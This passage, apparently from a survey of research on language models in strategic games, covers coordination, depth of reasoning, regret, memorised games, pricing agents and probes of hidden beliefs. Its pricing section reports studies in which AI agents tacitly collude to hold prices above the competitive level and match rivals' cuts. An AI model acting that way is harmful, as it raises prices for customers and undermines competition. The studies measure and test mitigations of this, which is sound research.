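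Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its preferred event every time, so the two chose the same event in only five rounds. GPT-4 scored 50 points and the program scored 35. If GPT-4 had followed the alternating pattern, each would have scored 85.

When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from round five onwards, and from round three when the prompt described a game between two strangers. When the researchers made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 alternated from round five. In an experiment with 195 people, this method also led to more successful coordination and raised the human players' average score by 0.74 points a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation but did not significantly change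 people's scores.

The missing step was using a correct prediction to choose a move. Models that reason before they answer may take this step without being told to, but it is still an open question whether current models take turns.

### A fixed level or a flexible one

Teo proposes that language models are static level-k players, where a model's size sets its level, which stays the same throughout a game. The evidence comes from the open-weight Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends with 44, so the equilibrium is to contribute nothing.

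People typically contribute about half at first and less in later rounds. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models contributed more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed end, but they did not reduce their contributions in a final round that the prompt had announced. Teo infers that the models recognise the category of game and retrieve a suitable way to play, without updating beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end.

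Flat contributions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Human contributions fall partly because cooperative players give less when others contribute little. A group of copies of one model may contain no low contributors, so even a player that updated its beliefs would have little reason to contribute less. The lack of last-round defection is stronger evidence, but it may be specific to these older models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models did switch to defecting in the last round of a finite game.

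Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested whether newer models can reason to a required depth. They first had to fix a flaw in earlier tests, where different levels of reasoning can lead to the same choice. Suppose two players divide ten items and a level-0 player claims six. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining four. A level-2 player expects a claim of four and so claims six, like the level-0 player.

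In these games, each level of reasoning leads to a different answer. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, with a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player and 8 for asking exactly 1 less. Levels 0, 1 and 2 ask for 70, 68 and 66. In a new game with five players in a ring, the answers for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot succeed just by subtracting the same number at each step.

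The prompt either described the opponent's level or let the model look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which the researchers generated with the quantal response formula. The table shows how often the models reached exactly the required level, for depths from 1 to 10. The last column uses the most precise opponents, with λ = 10 and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, opponent described | Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, opponent described | All four models, past choices only |
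|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet usually stopped one step short at depths beyond four. Each step it wrote was nearly always a correct best response, so it had trouble counting the steps rather than calculating them. Experiments with people seldom find more than about four levels of reasoning. But these prompts told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, so the results show how deeply the models can reason, not how deeply they would choose to reason unprompted. A model can have a low fitted level in one game and still be able to reason much further.

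The collapse in the Nash demand game may be largely due to how answers were marked. Both players demand between 1 and 20 points, and each receives their demand if the total is at most 20. Otherwise the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. Players at levels 0, 1 and 2 demand 20, 19 and 18. But the sampling formula makes a level-1 opponent demand 19 only about 41 percent of the time, and its other demands are usually lower. Against those choices, the official answer of 18 earns about 5.9 points on average, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5. The marking would count 15 as level 5, so a model could fail the test by making the most profitable demand against the play it had seen.

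### People and models in the same experiments

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used six language models to repeat two experiments originally run on people. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted either a fixed number of rounds or until a random draw ended it. A game with no chance of a second round is a one-round game, whatever the prompt's wording. The table gives the rates of cooperation, with simple averages in the last two columns.

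| Description of the game | People | All six models | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10% | 16% | 31% | 9% |
| Continues with probability 0 | 9% | 33% | 81% | 9% |
| Continues with probability 1/2 | 27% | 38% | 83% | 20% |
| Continues with probability 3/4 | 38% | 38% | 82% | 14% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models overreact to words about the future and respond too little to its actual probability. The two Claude models produced most of the average overreaction. The other four cooperated about as rarely as people did in the one-round games, whichever description they received. The models therefore differ too much to be treated as one group in such comparisons, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated and Claude 3.5 almost always did when a probability was stated.

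The other experiment was Rock-Paper-Scissors against two programs that played in predictable patterns. People beat both programs. The models beat the first by an average of 4.5 rounds out of 50 and lost to the second by 6.4. A single habit could explain both results. After losing, the models tended to switch to the option their previous choice would have beaten, so a model that lost with rock against paper would next pick scissors. The first program usually repeated a winning choice, so it played paper again and lost. The second usually moved from paper to rock after a win, which beat the model's scissors. The models kept the habit even against the second program. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that nearly always found the equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, finished 20 rounds behind that program.

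Comparing these studies with the early ones suggests that models have improved more clearly at calculating best responses than at learning from an opponent's behaviour. By 2026, open models could calculate long chains of best responses, which GPT-4 often failed to do in Fan and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues also found in 2023 that models missed many simple patterns in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Zheng and colleagues found something similar in 2025, and the 2026 results vary greatly between games. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026.

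### Learning to play with little regret

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, set a different standard for play over many rounds. Regret is the difference between the losses a player suffered and the losses it would have suffered by sticking to the best single option throughout:

Regret = Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t) − min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a)

Here a_t is the choice in round t and ℓ_t(a) is the loss option a would have caused in that round. In a game, a loss is a payoff with its sign reversed. A player is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below.

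If every player in a repeated game is no-regret, their combined play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed option. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. A player can have low regret and still play poorly. When GPT-4 chose football ten times against the alternating program, it had zero regret, because always choosing ballet would have earned only 35 points. GPT-4 could have earned 85 points by alternating, but regret only compares its play with fixed options.

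Park and colleagues told the models after each round what each of their options would have earned, but did not show them the payoff tables. GPT-4 had low regret in most of these games, including random ones with three or four players, and often did better than standard learning algorithms. In another test, with 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o received only the running totals. Its regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.52 to 0.6 for the algorithms. At those rates, doubling the number of rounds would raise GPT-4o's regret by about 80 percent and the algorithms' regret by 43 to 52 percent.

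Their explanation starts with the text that people write. Suppose a website records how often a user clicks on each film, and the user then names a favourite. The clicks are noisy evidence of the user's taste, and the favourite is the best choice for that taste. A model that learns to predict such text has to estimate the favourite from the clicks.

To put this in symbols, let z(a) be the true loss from option a, and let the text contain t records, each equal to z plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation s. The text then names the option with the smallest z. Given the records, and with little prior information, z also follows a bell curve, centred on the average record and with standard deviation s/√t. A well-trained model should therefore name option a with the probability that a minimises this average plus noise. Multiplying by t leaves the choice unchanged, so a is the option with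 the smallest value of

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(a) + s√t·ε(a)

where each ε(a) is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. This is quantal response to the total losses, with bell-shaped noise instead of the Gumbel noise that gives the softmax formula. It is also a known no-regret algorithm, called follow-the-perturbed-leader. If s is 1 and option A's loss is lower by 0.2 on average, the model picks A 76 percent of the time after 25 records and 92 percent after 100.

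The derivation explains how noisy play could be useful and could arise from ordinary text prediction. Park and colleagues call it hypothetical because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. They tested it by estimating from some of GPT-4's choices how noisy its play was, then using that estimate to predict other choices. The predictions were good only on the problems where GPT-4 had low regret.

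In one of the failures, the program assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two options GPT-4 had given the higher probability, and 0 to the other. A player that puts all its probability on one option loses 10 every round, while at least one fixed option loses an average of no more than 5. Choosing evenly between the two would have limited the expected loss to 5 a round. The theorem covers sequences like this one, so a model that had learned what the theory describes should have done well on it. GPT-4 also did well on a sequence in which the better option alternated, because it recognised the pattern, which a rule based only on total losses cannot do. The theory may describe part of what GPT-4 does, but it doesn't explain either of these results.

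### Games the models have read about

Textbooks and websites discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma at length, so a model can give the right answer without analysing the payoffs. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered perfectly on named textbook games. They also gave it unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs and asked for both players' strategies. An answer counted as correct if the players' combined gain from switching to their best responses would be small. With four attempts, the model succeeded on 34 percent of games with two options per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five.

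The model did badly on the two-option games, since always picking the option with the best worst case would have succeeded on 72 percent of them. Showing it three solved examples reduced its success rate to 10 percent. After training on correct solutions to only two- and three-option games, it solved 61 percent of five-option games. A network of this size can therefore learn to approximate equilibria, though ordinary training had not taught this model to do so.

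The two tests differed in more than familiarity. A textbook dilemma can be answered by naming one action, while many random games require exact probabilities. The model also had to answer in a strict format, and under the same rules a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8 percent of the time. Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest that newer models can calculate in unfamiliar games when they have room to reason. They also cite a 2026 study by Georgousis and others in which models kept playing the standard strategy after a change in payoffs had made it wrong. So models may be able to calculate but still rely on memory when a game looks familiar.

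### Stories and concessions

The story around a game can also influence choices, and Lorè and Heydari (2024) found that for some models it can matter more than the payoffs. Consistent with this, Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5 percent of the time in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt said there would be one round, and every time when it said the game would continue with probability 0. But GPT-4 was just as unforgiving when Akata and colleagues presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. The influence of a story therefore has to be measured for each model and game.

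A third explanation is that training makes models too agreeable to bargain hard. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that the training on human ratings that can make models sycophantic may also lead them to concede early in negotiations, but they do not test this. Teo's results give it some support, since the instruction-tuned Qwen models started with higher contributions than the versions without that training. But agreeableness in conversation evidently doesn't always carry over to choices in a game. GPT-4 had also been trained as a helpful assistant, yet it kept defecting after its partner defected once, and it kept choosing its own preferred option in the Battle of the Sexes.

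### Telling memory from calculation

The simplest control for these influences is to disguise the game. The standard prompt in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) names the Prisoner's Dilemma and describes two prisoners facing years in jail, which makes the game easy to recognise. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the options are the colours blue and yellow, and the prompt doesn't mention the game's name or a prison. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaces the words rock, paper and scissors, because models may prefer some labels to others. A model can still recognise a disguised game from its payoffs.

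Changing the payoffs is a stronger test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses four versions of each game: the original, one with a new story and new labels, one that also shifts the numbers, and one in which the familiar answer is no longer the best one. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always earns more than defecting. A model that still defects is probably repeating the familiar answer. One that cooperates may have worked from the payoffs or may simply tend to cooperate, so its choices in the original version matter too. The study also tests separately whether the model can name the game, and includes a version of the prompt that names it.

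In an altered ultimatum game, one player offers a split and the other gets 40 points for refusing, so the second player should turn down any offer below 40. But the same model plays both roles, so if it never offers less than 40, the test cannot show whether it would accept a lower offer. Pairing the model with a program that makes low offers would test this.

The opposite control keeps the payoffs fixed and changes other parts of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and varies the format of the player's persona, the framing of the instructions and the way the prompt records past rounds. It runs each version 30 times, both between two copies of a model and against four fixed programs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same game with newer closed models, including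 GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed programs help to explain any change in cooperation. When two copies play each other, a small initial change in one copy's play can affect the other's and grow over the rounds. A program that always cooperates cannot retaliate, so a change in the model's play against it must come from the model's response to the prompt and the record of play.

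## Why pricing agents keep prices high

Two firms that sell similar products face a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave this problem to language models and told them to maximise long-run profit. The models settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could communicate only through their prices. The current version of the paper, dated August 2026, includes a test of GPT-5.2.

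### GPT-4 in a market with two sellers

Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period both agents set a price at the same time, and firm i sold

qᵢ = 100 · exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units at a cost of 1 each. This is the softmax formula again, with customers choosing between the two products and buying nothing. A firm that maximises its current profit should charge 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), where s is its share of the customers. If both firms do this, each has a share of 0.47, charges 1.47 and earns 22.3 per period. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and economists call it the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would gain nothing from customers who switched between them. It would charge 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), or 1.92, and earn 33.7 from each product.

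Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had the market to itself. Its prompt contained the cost, a price ceiling, the results of the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period, but not the demand formula.

The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both asked for long-run profit and encouraged the agent to explore. The first, P1, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Over the last 50 periods, P2 agents charged an average of 1.69 and earned 28.6. P1 agents charged significantly more, sometimes above 1.92, and their profits were close to the monopoly level. P1 agents knew without being told that undercutting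 sells more, since they answered correctly in all 20 trials when asked. In 21 runs with P1, GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79 and earned 27.2.

### When the threat of a price war works

Suppose that each firm earns 10 per period if both keep their prices high and 6 if both price competitively. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once, after which its rival prices competitively for ever. This is the grim trigger strategy that GPT-4 played in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to profit one period later, so that profit two periods later counts δ², and so on. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

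10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9. At δ = 0.6, high prices are worth 25 and undercutting is worth 24, while at δ = 0.5, high prices are worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21. In general, δ must be at least (U − H)/(U − C), where U is the profit from undercutting, H the profit from high prices and C the competitive profit. The threat of competitive pricing is credible because it is the best response to a rival that prices competitively.

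Applying this formula to the market in the experiment shows how little patience high prices require.

| Price both firms charge | Profit per firm | Profit from the best undercut | Smallest δ that sustains the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 0.09 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 0.26 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 41.2 | 0.39 |

Two firms with δ above 0.39 could therefore sustain any price from 1.47 to 1.92. This is an instance of the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The economist James Friedman proved in 1971 that trigger strategies can sustain any payoffs that are better for every player than those of the one-period equilibrium.

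The theorem allows for high prices but doesn't predict them, because always charging 1.47 is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. An average price of 1.69 or 1.79 is therefore weak evidence that the firms are using a punishment strategy. A firm's response to a rival's price cut would be better evidence.

### Prices that move together

Fish and colleagues first looked for punishment in the prices of the original runs. They used a regression to predict each agent's price from its own previous price and its rival's. With P1, when the rival's previous price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price was about 1 cent lower. With P2, it was 0.2 cents lower. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, especially with P1. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods.

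But a firm that had no intention of punishing its rival would also follow a price cut, because its most profitable price falls when its rival becomes cheaper. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that between the competitive and monopoly prices, such a firm would lower its price by about 4 cents for every 10 cents its rival cuts. GPT-4's response was smaller. Tran and Yu also ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with instructions that only current profit counted, which removes any reason to punish. The regression coefficient for gpt-oss-20b was 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

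*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a replication with DeepSeek-V3.1 that gives another reason to doubt that stronger punishment keeps prices high. Agents again charged more with P1 than with P2, but they responded more strongly to the rival's last price with P2. If stronger punishment kept prices up, we would expect the stronger response with P1.

### Sentences planted in the agents' plans

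The agents' written plans provide evidence that is not available from prices alone. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, according to a measure of semantic similarity. About 60 percent of the 221 came from P1 agents.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period of each run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, about 4 percent of the monopoly markup. It rose by 0.058 with P2 and 0.020 with P1, perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both the rise and the fall, since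 the researchers did it in both experiments.

The experiment therefore shows that the plans influence the price. It is weaker evidence that a belief about retaliation influences the price, because each planted sentence also contained advice. One began "Avoid drastic price drops", and an agent could follow that advice without any expectation about its rival. Planting the advice without mentioning a price war would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the belief. The experiment also does not test whether the rival would retaliate.

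Tran and Yu found that what a model writes about retaliation is a poor guide to how it behaves. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of its responses, but it responded to price cuts by lowering its own price no more than a firm maximising its current profit would.

### Forcing one firm to cut its price

For a more direct test, Tran and Yu copied a running market. In the copy, they lowered one firm's price by 10 percent for a single period, then let both versions continue. The difference between the two versions shows how the other firm responded to the cut. The method works for closed models because the agent's entire memory is text in its prompt, which can be copied. However, OpenAI's interface reproduces random draws only approximately, which adds noise.

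The table shows their results with the P1 prompt from the original experiment. The third column gives the other firm's response one period later, and the last gives the response of a firm that maximises current profit.

| Model and goal | Average price | Response per 10 cents of the cut | Response without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, long-run profit | 2.03 | 10.1 cents | 3.7 cents |
| GPT-5.2, current profit only | 1.48 | 4.5 cents | 4.0 cents |
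| gpt-oss-20b, long-run profit | 1.53 | 2.3 cents | 4.1 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b, long-run profit | 1.54 | 4.2 cents | 4.0 cents |

GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full when it had a reason to care about the future. When only current profit mattered, it charged almost exactly the competitive price and responded to the cut barely more than it should have. Both results agree with the theory of repeated games. One of its plans included the rule "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Matching is milder than a price war, but it means that undercutting wins extra customers for only one period.

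Tran and Yu then checked whether the written rule was enough to make the agent match price cuts. They took a session in which both firms charged about 1.81, kept the price history and the plans, and changed only the goal. With the original long-run goal and the same history, the agent had matched every cut. With the new goal, it could still read the rule, but it lowered its price by 4.0 cents for every 10 cents of its rival's cut, close to the 4.3 cents expected without punishment.

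The evidence is thin, however. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at a cartel-like price between the competitive and monopoly levels. One settled far above the monopoly price, two settled low, and the other three either had not settled or had very unequal prices. Average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Prices also started high and fell slowly. Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 runs had a lower average price, 1.79 instead of 2.03, possibly because they were three times as long.

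### What a forced cut can miss

Even a clear response to a forced price cut may not come from a punishment strategy. The best-studied case is Q-learning, an older method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The program tries prices at random early on and later keeps to the ones that seem best. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that two such programs learned to set high prices in the market that Fish and colleagues later adopted. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own and then both prices recovered, which looked like punishment followed by forgiveness.

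Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced this pattern in 1,024 pairs of programs. But in 960 of them, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*. This alone does not rule out punishment, because a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price. The profit results are stronger evidence against punishment. A one-period undercut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, but the best possible plan of undercutting, calculated against each rival's fixed table, raised a program's profit by an average of 17.5 percent. On this account, prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found that plan.

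Each program had also adapted to its particular partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs, the average price fell from 67 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13 percent. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports reward and punishment in every run it retained, but it also tested only a one-period price cut, so it does not show whether a longer plan would have been profitable.

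Language models don't learn from a table, and they start with much more knowledge about markets, but the criticism still applies to the test. GPT-5.2's responses to a forced price increase and to a rival that keeps undercutting are unknown. In ordinary play, its agents followed price cuts more closely than price rises, but the difference could be due to chance.

### High prices without a threat

Some agents seem to charge high prices out of habit. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, Qwen3-32B charged 1.91, almost the monopoly price. It still charged 1.88 when only current profit counted, although a firm that ignores future profit should charge 1.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, its price fell to the equivalent of 1.59. Changing the currency in this way doesn't alter any equilibrium, so the model must have been reacting to the numbers themselves. The same change affected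 prices in six of the seven setups they tested. But currency had no significant effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 in Garra's runs.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 less patient by adding to P2 that profit received sooner is always better. The average price stayed at 1.69. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the prompt did not specify how much better. An agent that gave next period's profit a weight of 0.9 would follow the instruction and could still sustain the monopoly price.

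Copying is another possible habit. An agent that sees a long record of high prices may repeat them, and one that copies its rival's last price will match cuts without any plan to deter them. Tran and Yu produced both kinds of agent by training the small model Qwen3-0.6B against different opponents. Against an opponent that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high. Against one that repeatedly undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. When each trained model played a copy of itself, both pairs charged about 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an outsider who saw only prices and profits could not have told them apart. In the first pair, neither firm reacted to a forced price cut, and the cut was profitable. In the second, the other firm matched the cut, and the cut lost money. The second result appeared in only four of nine training runs.

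If both sellers use the same model, a shared bias could raise both prices without either seller responding to the other. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, model this possibility with a parameter for the LLM's built-in propensity toward high prices. Mixing models from different companies is a natural test, but the results so far conflict. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents weakened collusion, while Lee's larger experiment found no general effect.

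### Four companies' models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four firms in a similar market and gave them the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The firms captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion when all four used Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 percent with DeepSeek. They captured none with GPT-5 nano, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

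In mixed markets, Gemini charged the highest price both at the start and after prices settled. After that, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts, and its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. High prices in these markets therefore didn't depend on the price leader reliably punishing undercuts. Fish and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent. The P2 agent charged less and earned more.

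The wording of the prompt can affect prices more than any of these differences. With DeepSeek-V3.1, prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with P1 and 29 percent with P2, and the average P2 price was below that level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. This is far below the competitive price, so the agents gave up profit to follow the instruction. In Garra's experiment, a warning that the market was monitored had a weaker effect, lowering the average P1 price from 1.73 to 1.58.

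Similar behaviour appears in other markets. In repeated auctions, GPT-4 agents bid well below the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, but almost the full value when it stressed that higher bids win more often. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which firms run by language models chose quantities of several goods and divided the market between them without communicating.

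There is thus good evidence that some models set high prices under some prompts, including models newer than GPT-4. Punishment is a plausible reason for the high prices in GPT-5.2, whose responses to forced price cuts and to a change of goal both fit the theory. For GPT-4, the subject of the original finding, the evidence for punishment is still the regression and the planted sentences, because neither Fish and colleagues nor Tran and Yu tested its response to a forced price cut.

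## What the inside of open models shows about beliefs and choices

In a typical game model, a player observes something, forms a belief about what it can't see, and chooses the best response to that belief. An outsider sees only the observations and the choice, and has to guess the belief. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the belief in the network. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this with three models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They found that the models often failed to work out hidden facts from the evidence, and often failed to act on what they had worked out.

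There is a reason to expect a language model to form beliefs of this kind. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains it for a network trained on records of poker games. Players' cards are hidden but affect their moves, so the best prediction of the next move is

P(next move) = Σ P(hand | moves so far) × P(next move | hand, moves so far)

where the sum runs over all possible hands. Suppose a player has a strong hand with probability 0.3, and raises 80 percent of the time with a strong hand and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The chance of a raise is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 percent. A network that predicts moves well therefore has a use for an estimate of the hand. But the argument covers only prediction. Pretraining gives a network no reason to pick the most profitable move unless the players in its training text usually did so.

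### Three models and three games

Sobotka and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. They ran the first two in quantised form, with the weights rounded to save memory.

In the first game, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability unknown to the model. The payoffs were random numbers from 0 to 10. The second game was a simplified form of poker in which three copies of a model each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.

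The third was The Chameleon, a party game for four players. Three of them know which of sixteen words is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player says one related word, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or by guessing the secret word.

| Game | Hidden facts | Trials | Trials kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated A-or-B games | Opponent's strategy or type; Nash equilibrium | 4,000 | 800 |
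| Poker | An opponent's card | 2,000 | 400 |
| The Chameleon | Secret word; who the chameleon is | 1,168 | about 230 |

### Reading a belief with a probe

As a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In gpt-oss-20b, each list has 2,880 numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts some fact.

To build a probe, the researchers ran a game prompt through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token before the model named its move. They knew the hidden fact because they had set up the game. They used 65 percent of the trials to find the probe weights that best predicted this fact, without changing the language model. They used another 15 percent to choose settings such as the layer, and the rest to test the probe.

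For example, suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), and the probe's weights for "the opponent will play A" are (0.6, 0.2, −0.1). The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, which softmax turns into a probability of 57 percent.

The researchers also asked each model to state its belief, given the same game record. The probes were more accurate than these stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts compared: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The stated belief was more accurate for the fifth, the secret word, but the researchers had no trained probe for it. They used a cruder method, comparing the hidden state with the model's own representation of each word.

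The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds or thousands of correct answers and the models had no examples to learn from. This training may explain part of the difference.

### Checking who does the inferring

A hidden state also contains a record of the prompt, so the probe itself might compute the answer from that record. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of weighted sum to the raw information in the prompt, such as the past moves and the payoffs, and compared it with the probe for Llama. This weighted sum predicted the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting moves, almost as well as the probe did. For the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, it did no better than chance, while the probe did well above chance. A weighted sum of the raw numbers can't calculate either of these, so the network must have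 done part of the calculation.

A second check measured how many bits it would take to send the opponent's type to someone who already had the hidden states. Hidden states from the early layers did not shorten the message. Those from the best layer shortened it to 54 percent of its full length for Llama, 55 percent for Qwen and 83 percent for gpt-oss. If the probe were working out the type itself from the prompt, the message should have been shorter at the early layers too, since they also carry a record of the prompt.

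These checks show that the network transforms the evidence, but not that it does so to form a belief. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs in complicated ways, so fitting the same probes to an untrained copy would be a useful further control.

### More steps and more rounds

The researchers made the inference harder by telling the model that its opponent was one of two types. In the one-step version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, such as 28 and 63 percent. In the two-step version, each type had one probability for blue rounds and another for red rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type, so the model first had to work out the equilibrium strategies.

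For the larger models, the probes identified the type correctly more than 75 percent of the time with one step and less than 65 percent with two. Guessing would be right half the time. With three steps, accuracy stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

Weaker evidence may explain part of the three-step result. In the researchers' sample prompts, a perfect observer of 15 rounds would identify the type about 92 percent of the time in the one-step version but only 78 percent in the three-step version, where the two types play A about 51 and 70 percent of the time. Weaker evidence is less likely to explain the first drop, because in the red rounds of the two-step sample one type plays A 82 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, which makes the types easier to tell apart than with one step.

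The models also updated their beliefs less well as a game went on. If the first type plays A 28 percent of the time and the second plays it 63 percent, then by Bayes' rule each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 28/63, or 0.44, and each B should multiply them by 72/37, or 1.95, in every round. Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount early on and by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had halved by round 10 in the A-or-B games and by the third turn in the other two. Stated beliefs also drifted, so the probes can't be the only cause.

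### Good information and poor moves

To measure the second step, the researchers calculated what each of the three models would have earned in 1,000 A-or-B games if it had always chosen the best response to its decoded belief. Each model's expected payoff would have improved in about 95 percent of games. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. It would have scored about 97.5 if it had always chosen the best response to its decoded belief.

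The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison uses the probabilities a model gives to A and B. Even a model that gave the better option a 99 percent chance would have room to improve. The score of 34.4 is more informative. A player would get this score by picking the better option 67 percent of the time, regardless of the stakes.

The payoff result also relies on the belief about the opponent's strategy, and that strategy is the hidden fact that the raw record predicts almost as well as the probe does. The result therefore shows that Llama didn't make good use of information it had, but not that Llama had formed a belief from it. The models' stated beliefs are better evidence of a gap between belief and action, because the models often failed to choose the best response to those beliefs too.

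One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but B's probability was much lower and varied widely when B was the best response. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs.

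### Changing the belief inside the network

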